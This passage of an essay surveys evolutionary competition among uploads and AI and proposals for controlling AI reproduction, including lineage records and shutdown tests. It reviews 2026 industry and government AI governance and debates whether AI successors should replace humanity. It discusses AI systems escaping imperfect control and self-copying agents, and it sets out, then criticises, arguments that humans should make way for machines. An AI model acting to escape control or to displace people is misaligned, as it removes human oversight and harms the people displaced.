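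Bostrom accepts that he can't rule this out, but he has several doubts. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves don't need mates. They may also have less wasteful ways to prove their quality. A bank deciding on a loan looks at the applicant's accounts and ignores the expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off pointless. Even if extravagant displays survived, they might be a kind nobody should welcome, like the potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest where Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

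### Copies of the best workers

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in more detail than anyone else what a society of uploads might be like. He calls them ems, short for emulations. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, most ems are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive humans, they work most of the time, and competition drives their wages down to little more than the cost of running them. This is close to Bostrom's second scenario, but Hanson doesn't regard it as a disaster. Ems would be spared the miseries of human poverty, because they need never feel hunger or pain, and pleasant virtual surroundings cost almost nothing compared with running a mind. He thinks such lives could be well worth living. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) similarly describes descendants whose lives are as hard as those of most wild animals, but who "can still find value, nobility,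 and happiness in their lives".

He is right that a hard life can be a good one. Most humans who ever lived were poor, and they sang and loved their children. But this doesn't show that competition would select for hard lives that are good. Assadi notes that digital workers might evolve to take more joy in their work or to be more afraid of doing it badly. An employer who cared only about output would have no reason to prefer joyful workers to fearful ones unless the joyful ones got more done.

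Ems could also compete in groups. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, as worker bees do. Suppose a lawyer's emulation works 8 hours out of every 24 and averages 60 percent of her best performance. Her computer then produces the equivalent of 4.8 hours of her best work a day. A superorganism would instead save a copy of her at her best, run a duplicate of it for each short task, and delete the duplicate when the task was done. The same computer would then produce 24 hours of her best work a day, five times as much.

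The method requires emulations that don't mind being deleted. Some people already hold views that might allow this. A copy that believes it survives as long as someone continues with its memories and character may think of being deleted after an hour as losing the memory of an evening out. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. A superorganism could breed for such attitudes by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the ones that turned out best and deleting the rest.

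Emulations that refused these terms would find it hard to earn a living. If computers cost a dollar an hour and an ordinary emulation earned just that, a superorganism that got 20 percent more work out of each machine could offer $1.10 an hour for computers and still make a profit. The ordinary emulation could no longer pay its rent. Shulman thinks superorganisms would have a similar advantage in war. If a country could destroy its rival by striking first, but would lose 90 percent of its own population in the retaliation, people who care about their own survival would be horrified at the prospect. To a superorganism, the loss would be much like an ordinary day's deletions, because it could make new copies on the hardware it captured.

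Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman overestimates the value of shared aims. The parts of a brain share aims closely, members of a family or firm less so, and nations much less, which suggests that sharing aims gets harder at larger scales. Copies that learn different jobs grow apart, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. Property, contracts and trade already let strangers cooperate easily. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for itself.

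This is a good objection to the idea that superorganisms would grow to the size of a civilization, but it is less reassuring about the emulations themselves. The minds that multiply would still be those willing to accept an early death, whether out of loyalty or under Hanson's contracts.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. He distinguishes two senses in which rivals might outcompete them. The rivals might take over their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while their share of the total population and wealth kept falling.

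Even if the second process is slow, it can eventually leave eudaemonic agents with a small share of resources. Suppose they start with 99 percent of all resources, and their holdings grow one percentage point more slowly per period than those of their rivals. With continuous growth, they own 99 × *e*^(−0.01*t*) times as much as their rivals after *t* periods. The two sides own equal amounts when *t* = ln 99 / 0.01, or after about 460 periods. (If the growth rates are 4 and 5 percent, compounded once per period, this takes about 480.) After another 460 periods of continuous growth, the eudaemonic agents hold 1 percent.

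A span of 460 periods is 460 years if each period lasts a year, but only about fifteen months if the economy of uploads moves so fast that each period lasts a day.

The losers might not feel that they were losing. If their resources grew by 4 percent a year, they would be about 98 million times as rich by the time their share fell to half. That much growth is hardly possible on one planet, and once no unclaimed resources are left, one side can grow only at the other's expense. Bostrom compares the rivals to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have used for something worthwhile. He grants that a falling share is not always a loss, since robots without feelings might own most of the economy and still leave eudaemonic agents better off if the robots had created the wealth they owned.

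Property rights might keep eudaemonic agents from going extinct even as their share shrinks. Bostrom doubts that these rights would last forever, because the more productive side could steal or persuade governments to change the law in its favour. Even open war would not necessarily wipe out the eudaemonic agents. Unlike competing plant species, agents on opposite sides could form alliances, and some eudaemonic agents might strike a good bargain with the winners.

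### The race for empty space

Most resources anyone could ever own lie outside the solar system and belong to nobody. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what would happen if many independent groups raced to claim them. In the model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that arrives safely builds a colony, which sends out more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis that nobody has reached, so whoever lands first gets it.

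The fastest colonists are at the front, so after enough generations the front contains only those who put everything into speed. They stay at each oasis just long enough to launch the next seeds, and ignore what they leave behind. Most seeds die on the way, and on average only one from each oasis founds a new colony, so toughness is very valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey, a seed that runs half the risk per light year will survive one time in a million, because the square root of a trillionth is a millionth. A million tougher seeds will then found as many colonies, on average, as a trillion plain ones. A colony that used resources for music or comfort would have less left for toughness and would fall behind.

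In a later account, Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and moves on. He gives this forecast at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. The model depends on technology that no longer improves, colonists with varied aims, and a great many generations. *Space races* questions the last condition. Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many chances to act, but colonists who could travel very long distances in one trip would need few generations.

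Hanson (2003) was less modest about the general principle, writing on a mailing list that nobody can take charge of evolution in the long run unless a single power controls the whole universe.

### Winning first and living afterwards

Shulman may have given the best answer to both Bostrom and Hanson. He imagines two civilizations that start to colonize space at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand. The Eudaimonians want the universe to contain as many rich, happy lives as possible. The Eudaimonians would soon fall behind if they stopped to build cities at every star, but they could expand as fast as the Locusts and build the cities later, once the most distant reachable galaxies had owners.

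They would only have to carry the instruction to do so. A probe that can cross space and build a colony already needs an enormous amount of information, and Shulman suggests that one more instruction might slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonian probe would fall a hundredth of a light year behind and, at close to the speed of light, arrive about four days late. That delay matters far less than luck in where the stars are. The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

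In the earlier example, the eudaemonic agents lost half of everything because they grew one percentage point more slowly. If patience reduced the gap to a billionth of a percentage point, the same loss would take 460 billion periods.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued more generally that selection favours patience. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and both earn 5 percent a year, but one spends 4 percent of the fortune each year and the other spends 1 percent. After a century, the second is nearly nineteen times as rich as the first, whether the second investor's aims are charitable or selfish. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and acquire resources in the meantime, so selection need not remove humane aims if they are long-term.

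In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano applies similar reasoning to a world in which an AI with bad aims controls 1 percent of resources and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and every group copied whatever the AI did to gain influence, then by symmetry each group should do as well as the AI, and humans should end up with 99 percent of the influence. The assumption in the title is that humans can copy any such strategy. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor.

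These arguments expose a gap in Bostrom's. Selection acts on what agents do, and a patient Eudaimonian behaves almost exactly like a Locust until the race is over. Bostrom noticed that eudaemonic powers that foresaw defeat might cut back on their worthwhile activities early, but he counted this as a loss, where Shulman would see an investment. Hanson's own model also allows this strategy. Colonists who divert a tiny fraction of their resources to settling the oases far behind the front can stay competitive for a long time, and their choices largely determine what the settled regions are like afterwards.

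The strategy protects the Eudaimonians' aims, but everyone born during the race may still have to live like a Locust. If consciousness slows the probes down, the Eudaimonians may have to send unconscious machines and trust them to create conscious beings at the end.

It also fails if the race never ends. Locusts who have run out of empty stars may attack their neighbours, and the first civilization to spend its wealth on happy lives would then be the easiest target. Hanson assumes that defending a developed star takes far fewer resources than conquering it, but nobody has experience of such a war. Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones. One commenter guessed in response that doing nothing about locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent, and thought that serious precautions would be necessary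 if defenders in space did not have a large enough advantage.

The humane aims must also last until the end, and the race would not preserve them, because a probe that had lost its final instruction would travel just as fast as one that still had it. Error-correcting codes could protect the instruction's wording, but not how minds would understand it after a million years of racing.

Some humane aims limit how an agent may pursue them. Shulman's superorganisms get ahead by creating and deleting vast numbers of minds, which the Eudaimonians may think wrong even if the eventual result is good. The Eudaimonians are also easier to threaten. An enemy could demand a star system in return for sparing a billion happy people, but this wouldn't work on the Locusts, who have no happy people to protect and don't value happiness. Training may also favour AI systems with simpler aims, since it is easier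 to check how many probes a system has launched than how well people are living.

Finally, Shulman's plan requires patience. Most people care much more about their own next few decades than about distant galaxies, and Hanson has said the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it. But a probe designed to fill the universe with paperclips can wait as long as one designed to fill it with happy people. If both wait equally well, each side will end with roughly the share it started with, so a humane group that starts with 1 percent would end with about 1 percent.

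## Whether coordination could keep evolution under control

Patience may not be enough to protect humane agents, so Bostrom considers a more ambitious response, changing the terms of the competition. He knows of no principle of evolution that rules this out. He also argues that being fitter does not make an agent deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing.

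Controlling evolution takes coordination, because rivals would outcompete any group that acted alone. People could try to stop agents with the wrong aims from arising, or they could change the conditions of competition so that such agents no longer do best.

### Preventing bad variants

Copying errors are the easiest part of the problem. Technicians could compare an upload with its original several times before running it. Engineers could also encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines, so that almost any random change would break the machine instead of giving it new aims. But aims could still drift, because even exact copies keep learning.

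Bostrom's most serious objection is that some of the unwanted variants already exist. At least a few people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make as many copies as possible and happily give up leisure to make more. Their copies would take over no matter how carefully everyone screened for new mutations, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as a complete solution, but he would still use it against clear and specific dangers, such as with laws against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

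### Changing what is fit

An agent's fitness depends on laws and institutions as well as on its abilities. A skilled pickpocket, for example, prospers only where policing is poor. Bostrom therefore rejects the objection that helping humane agents would mean propping up the weak, since a society's rules always help determine who is strong. He thinks a government should tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidize minds that keep them, rather than ban outsourcing. Uploads would then outsource only where the returns from doing so were greatest. He would leave harmless or useful agents alone, even if they felt nothing.

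Without a tax, people who value humane lives may fail to pay for them because of the free-rider problem. Suppose a million people would each give up $1,000 to make sure that such lives continue, and a fund could guarantee this if everyone contributed $100. If one contribution raises the chance of success by only one in a million, it is worth a tenth of a cent to the person who makes it. Each person therefore has a reason to spend the $100 on something else, and the fund fails although all of them wanted it to succeed.

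A small tax could keep faster-growing agents from ending up with nearly all the wealth. Suppose two types of agent each own 100 units of wealth, and in each period the faster type's wealth grows by 5 percent and the slower type's by 4 percent. Without a tax, the slower type's share of the total falls from half to about 28 percent after 100 periods, and to 1 percent after 480. Now suppose that at the end of each period the government takes a tenth of the faster type's gains and gives it to the slower type. In the first period this moves half a unit, leaving each type with 104.5. Both types then keep growing by 4.5 percent per period for as long as the policy lasts.

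The tax stops selection within one society, but not between societies. Suppose a neighbouring society consists only of the faster type, has no such tax, and grows by 5 percent per period. If the two societies start out equally rich, the untaxed one will be twice as rich as the other after about 145 periods and ten times as rich after about 480.

In his case for a singleton, Bostrom argues that a local power could control evolution among its own inhabitants, but would lose ground to other powers unless its policies happened to maximize its output. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could adopt generous policies that reduced its output without losing ground.

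### Whether control has to be global

How quickly the taxed society falls behind depends on how large a share of wealth it protects. If the slower type owned 1 percent of the wealth instead of half, the government could keep that share constant while the whole society grew by 4.99 percent per period. An untaxed neighbour would then need about 7,300 periods to become twice as rich. If a period were a year, a society content with a small humane minority would take longer to fall that far behind than writing has existed. If a period were a day, as in a fast economy of uploads, it would take only 20 years.

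Emigration might undermine the policy sooner than slow growth would. Faster agents could avoid the tax by moving to a neighboring territory, which would leave slower ones with nobody to subsidize them. So the government could not tax its most productive inhabitants more than it would cost them to leave.

However, a group of societies can also penalize those that stay outside. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, restricted its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals that were damaging it. A country that refused to join in order to sell cheap refrigerants would have lost many of its customers. Every country eventually joined without a world government to force them. Agreement was easier because chemical companies could develop substitutes and nobody expected the old refrigerants to bring any country world dominance.

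Bostrom might count a stable enough alliance of this kind as a singleton. His examples include a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance of leading powers, and a widespread moral code that includes means of enforcement. This definition is so broad that saying only a singleton could control evolution means little more than that the rules must bind everyone who could gain an advantage by breaking them. That condition is still hard to meet, but it doesn't require a single government in charge of everything.

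Controlling a few bottlenecks might be enough for a while. The most capable AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States can restrict who gets them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to ship such chips to Brazil or to four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, though it exempted companies with American headquarters. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. A single government can therefore influence what companies on the other side of the world can train.

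The need for such a rule also shows that control over a bottleneck can be evaded, since a company that can't import chips may be able to rent them abroad. Rivals can have bottlenecks too. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later that month. A government that controls chips can stop or delay a developer from training a new model, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or decide what aims a developer with enough chips will select for.

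### A ruler nobody could remove

Bostrom concedes that a singleton might reduce some dangers but increase the risk that "an oppressive regime could become global and permanent". Tyrannies have often ended because other countries defeated them, their subjects could flee, or people could see that life was better elsewhere, but under a world government there would be no other countries.

Suppose, for illustration, that in any given century a free government has a 10 percent chance of becoming tyrannical, and a tyranny with neighbours has a 50 percent chance of falling. In the long run, about one state in six would be a tyranny at any time. A world government with the same 10 percent risk but no chance of recovery would have only a 35 percent chance of still being free after a thousand years. AI could also make recovery less likely if it preserved a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. Under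 such a government, humanity would control which variants multiply but could no longer reverse a mistake.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbed anyone's life. It could even allow risky experiments, because it could step in later if they went wrong. But it would also have to prevent anyone inside it from overturning its constitution, and he thinks better surveillance or lie detection could help a singleton to form. These tools seem at odds with a government that leaves people alone. Finding every unauthorized copy of a program, for example, would require searching a great many computers.

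An agency that only licensed the largest AI training runs would be less dangerous, because those runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. It would also control less, since its licences would not cover small systems or existing copies. Countries could protect themselves further by keeping the right to leave, but a country that left could then undercut the rest. No obvious arrangement completely avoids both dangers.

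### Whether humanity can act as one

To direct its own evolution, humanity would need some way of making decisions, as a singleton does. People have pursued a common aim before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign against smallpox during the Cold War. But no country stood to gain from the spread of smallpox, and doctors could tell whether the campaign was working. People want very different things from AI, and many expect to profit from it.

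Even a fair vote might not reveal what humanity wants. Suppose three equally large groups must choose whether the world stops developing more capable AI, regulates it or races ahead. The cautious group would most like to stop, then to regulate, then to race. The moderate group prefers regulating, then racing, then stopping. The competitive group wants to race, but if it can't, it would rather everyone stopped than obey rules that its rivals might evade. Two of the three groups then prefer stopping to regulating, two prefer regulating to racing, and two prefer racing to stopping. Whatever humanity chose, a majority would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

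Parliaments face the same problem and still pass laws, because they have rules about which proposals come to a vote and in what order. Humanity could adopt similar rules, but the outcome would depend partly on who wrote them. This gives some support to Lewis's suspicion that "man's" power is really the power of some people over others. Collective control could still be possible, just as a country can be democratic even though its parliament's rules affect which laws pass.

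Bostrom warns against judging the prospects of a singleton by current politics. He points to a long historical trend towards larger-scale cooperation and suggests that a series of disasters could speed it up. This trend is weak evidence because it may not continue, which is much the same objection he raises to the Panglossian view of evolution.

### Three ways to control AI reproduction

The biologists and AI researchers who debated evolvable AI have proposed more limited kinds of control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralized human control, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, because they think imperfect control selects for systems that escape it. But no existing institution could exercise such control, and people all over the world already have copies of downloadable models.

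In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, people should base their decisions on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They compare the present with the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how new diseases pass from animals to humans, and stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. The comparison is a good reason to prepare early. The rule about worst outcomes is less helpful, because central control could also lead to permanent tyranny, and anyone who considered only that outcome would oppose the institution that Müller and colleagues want.

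Rana and Singh propose to find out which systems need special controls. They would assess whether a system can:

- copy itself or start new instances without help;
- pass on prompts, memories, tools or code;
- vary them, for example by rewriting or merging them;
- come under selection, whether from tests, customers or attempts to delete it;
- reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots and the like.

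The list adds access to the outside world to Lewontin's ingredients of evolution. Rana and Singh mention a recent system, Continual Harness, in which an AI agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. A test of the model alone would miss much of what such an agent can pass on. Rana and Singh would therefore require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, as breeders do, and to meet conditions before release. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke. Tests would also check that the agent still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar situations.

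These conditions are more practical than absolute control, but most are prohibitions, and a regulator would still need to know how much reproduction is too much. Epidemiologists measure the average number of new cases that each case causes, and a similar measure might help here. Suppose 1,000 unauthorized copies of an AI each make an average of 0.9 further copies before someone deletes them. The lineage will die out after about 10,000 copies in all. If each makes 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone will have about 117,000 copies.

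On this measure, control need not be perfect. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, because they only had to keep each case from causing more than one other on average. But every new copy could produce a variant that is harder to detect and raises the average above one. An average of 0.5 would be much safer than 0.9, because at 0.5 the lineage would end after about 2,000 copies and have fewer chances to improve.

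Boudry relies on many people selecting AIs independently. He writes in Quillette that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and he sees no need for that control to be central. Dispersing control avoids a world tyrant and limits the damage from bad judgment, since people can abandon one company's unpleasant AI for another's. It offers much less protection against an AI that spreads by itself. If 100 developers each had a 1 percent chance per year of accidentally releasing one, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one release within a year.

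These proposals can be combined. Many people could choose what AI systems are like, as Boudry prefers, while common rules prevented them from reproducing unsupervised. Such rules would resemble a version of Bostrom's minimal singleton that governs only reproduction. Every country where someone could release a self-copying system would have to enforce them.

### What the companies promised in 2026

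In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research. It warns that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement contained no commitments.

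Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the subject in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described a rare moment of agreement among the major AI companies, though other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes these promises but finds that the companies have not fully kept them, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

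On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and Anthropic was using the time to strengthen its safeguards. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory in January.

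A delay sets a company back more than a statement does. Six weeks is about 11 percent of a year, so a company that lost that much progress every year would be slightly worse off than under the 10 percent tax in the earlier example. Anthropic will lose less than this because its smaller-scale research continues. It also chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, and its rivals don't have to wait.

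Amodei drew the same conclusion about voluntary measures and proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed independent organizations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. Evaluators would have a legal right to work inside the companies. thezvi supports much of this but doubts that it would be strong enough, since a company could satisfy the law with reports that reveal little.

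The proposal would also fall well short of controlling the whole process. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to one that others don't join.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. Such limits would require an agreed way to measure intelligence beyond the human level and someone able to enforce them on every developer.

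### What the governments agreed

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The wording is almost the same, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote "AI".

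In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Lineage records like those Rana and Singh want could help establish where such an agent came from. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

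Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his remarks alongside a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi calls more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The understanding Bessent described is important, but a remark in a television interview does not bind either country as a treaty would, and neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance.

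On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His position makes some sense if the main danger is that China wins the race or that a global regulator abuses its power, but it does nothing about the danger that both countries' developers, fearing each other, select for capabilities that neither can control.

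Some measures are legally binding, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which applies to companies that sell AI there. But Rana and Singh note that such frameworks focus on matters like a system's intended use, transparency and human oversight. These rules matter, but they would not by themselves reveal when a product had become a population of agents that vary, persist and undergo selection.

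The American chip rule of November is also binding, and it acts on a real bottleneck. But it is part of the competition between the two countries rather than an agreement to limit it. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule was announced, and Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The rule may influence which country's AI systems spread, while leaving developers in both countries free to choose what they select for.

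## Extinction, merger or a worthy successor

If nobody controls what AI developers select for, people may share the world with minds that surpass them at everything, or lose the world to those minds. Some people call this prospect human extinction, and others call it humanity growing up. They can disagree so sharply because humanity could end in several ways, some much worse than others.

### Dying out or turning into something else

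The dodo died out in the seventeenth century and left no descendants. The species our ancestors belonged to a million years ago is also gone, but its line continued. Small changes added up over generations until biologists gave the descendants a different name. No mother and child ever belonged to different species, just as Latin became Italian without any mother and child speaking different languages. Palaeontologists call this kind of disappearance pseudoextinction.

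Some cases combine extinction and merger. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, but they had children with our ancestors, and most people of non-African descent inherited about 2 percent of their DNA from them.

A line of descent can continue without preserving anything good. Tapeworms descend from free-living flatworms that had a gut, which tapeworms have lost. If our descendants lost the ability to think or feel, their descent from us would be little comfort. So anyone who predicts that humanity will survive needs to specify whether they mean the species, the people now alive, human culture, or whatever makes human lives valuable. These four fare differently in three possible futures.

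| | Gradual enhancement | Everyone uploads | Unrelated AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Changes until it needs a new name | Ends with the last human body | Dies out |
| People alive at the time | Survive, unless they change too much | Disputed | Die |
| Culture | Continues and changes | Continues and changes | May continue, if the AI has learned it and uses it |
| What is valuable | Depends on which traits people choose | Depends on whether uploads are conscious and how they live | Depends on whether the AI is conscious and how it lives |

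Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, often hope for the first of these futures. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* says they expect our species to disappear "by climbing instead of falling". It cites as an example the philosopher Toby Ord, who loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because we are *Homo sapiens*.

Enhancement might change a person too much for them to survive it. If someone with a very long life lost 1 percent of their remaining childhood memories every year, they would have about 37 percent left after a century and less than 1 percent after five centuries. It isn't obvious that the child would still be alive in any sense that matters. But nobody remembers being a baby, and we don't usually think the baby has died.

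The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to show that people could survive uploading. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagines a robot surgeon opening the skull of a patient who is awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the simulation. If nothing feels different, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next one, until the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer. Moravec believed that a person is a pattern, which can move from one material to another. But a scanner that left the brain intact could produce the same program, and the original patient would then still be alive alongside their supposed continuation. Few people would accept the program's survival as their own and agree to die.

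Replacement by AI would end both the species and the people, though it could preserve much of their culture. Language models have already learned from more books than anyone could read. But storing a culture is different from living in it. Scholars can read Sumerian tablets, although nobody has grown up speaking Sumerian for about 4,000 years. Machines that stored every human song but had no use for them would preserve music even less fully than scholars have preserved Sumerian.

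### The case for making way

Moravec looked forward to machine successors. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals, which molecules like DNA first helped and later replaced. Moravec thought machines would soon take over from DNA in the same way, once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help. He called them our "mind children" because they would inherit our knowledge instead of our genes. He expected them to work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, while we faded away like elderly parents.

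Comparing AI successors to children is attractive because most parents are glad when their children surpass them. But elderly parents would die soon anyway, and their children do not normally take their place by force. By contrast, half of the people alive today are under about 31, and many hope to have human children.

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, considers the succession to digital intelligence inevitable and potentially good, according to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he gave four reasons why it is inevitable: no single authority decides for humanity, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton also compared the succession to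 the formation of stars and the origin of life, and thought people could choose to be proud of it.

His claim about power is weaker than it sounds. Power depends on votes, money and police as well as intelligence, so the cleverest people in a country rarely run it. An outcome can also be inevitable without being welcome. Everyone expects to die, but most people still try to delay it.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people should sometimes regard AI systems more as citizens than as tools, though he exempts systems such as self-driving vehicles. If an AI has interests of its own, he is right that people owe it something. But new citizens normally share a country with the people already living there rather than replace them. The rules of citizenship would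 also need to change for minds that can copy themselves, since an AI that could make a million copies of itself overnight would have enough votes to decide most local elections.

In his 2007 essay *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich goes much further and argues that people have a moral duty to replace themselves. He starts from the harm humans do by driving other species to extinction and by murdering, raping and discriminating against one another. He attributes much of this to evolution. Male lions and langur monkeys, for example, kill their rivals' infants, and Dietrich thinks a similar inheritance helps to explain why children with stepfathers are at greater risk of abuse. He therefore doubts education can solve the problem. But he believes the mind is a kind of computation, so engineers should one day be able to build machines with our capacity for art and science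 but without our worst impulses. Once they have, he wants humans to leave the planet to the machines.

Dietrich considers the objection that such machines would never feel awe. People came to science after thousands of years of myth and mystery, but the machines would receive it ready-made. Without a sense of wonder, they might create no art or important science. He replies that philosophy would give them that wonder, because they would be as puzzled as we are about why consciousness is so hard to explain, or whether an act is right because of its results.

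The plan rests on a doubtful view of what evolution has fixed. Historians estimate that the murder rate in western Europe has fallen from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one today, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain. Most stepfathers never harm a child. Dietrich also needs people he considers morally corrupt to succeed in designing morally superior beings. And he assumes the machines would be conscious, since otherwise nobody would be left to feel the wonder.

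Daniel Faggella, the founder of an AI research firm, gave this way of thinking its current slogan, "worthy successor." He means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor should be conscious, preferably with a richer range of experience than ours, and that it should keep expanding what life can do. Faggella compares life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it for a time. He doesn't think every powerful AI would be worthy, and he wants countries to coordinate so that companies don't rush to build an unworthy one.

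Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* reports on a meeting of AI researchers and transhumanists about the idea of a worthy successor. The article contrasts their view with a humanist one and quotes a blunt statement of the latter: "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!"

Faggella's demand for consciousness would rule out the society that Bostrom fears, which is rich but has no one conscious in it. Faggella's other criterion is harder to defend, because it resembles Julian Huxley's definition of progress as growing control over the environment and has the same weakness. A conscious conqueror who kept acquiring new powers would satisfy both criteria, and so would a miserable mind with an enormous range of powers.

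### The case for staying

The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, meaning changes that would take people far beyond what any human can now do. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts that the resulting beings might have good lives. But he argues that what is worth valuing depends partly on what kind of being one is, so a life can be good for a posthuman even if it would not be good for a human to become one.

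Growing up is a difficult case for this argument. A five-year-old who loves cartoons will become an adult who would rather read novels or fall in love, and nobody thinks this harms her. Agar needs to show that radical enhancement is more like becoming an owl than growing up. He could point out that the adult usually still knows some of the people she loved at five and can remember why she liked the cartoons. If enhancement preserved such relationships and memories, his argument would be much weaker.

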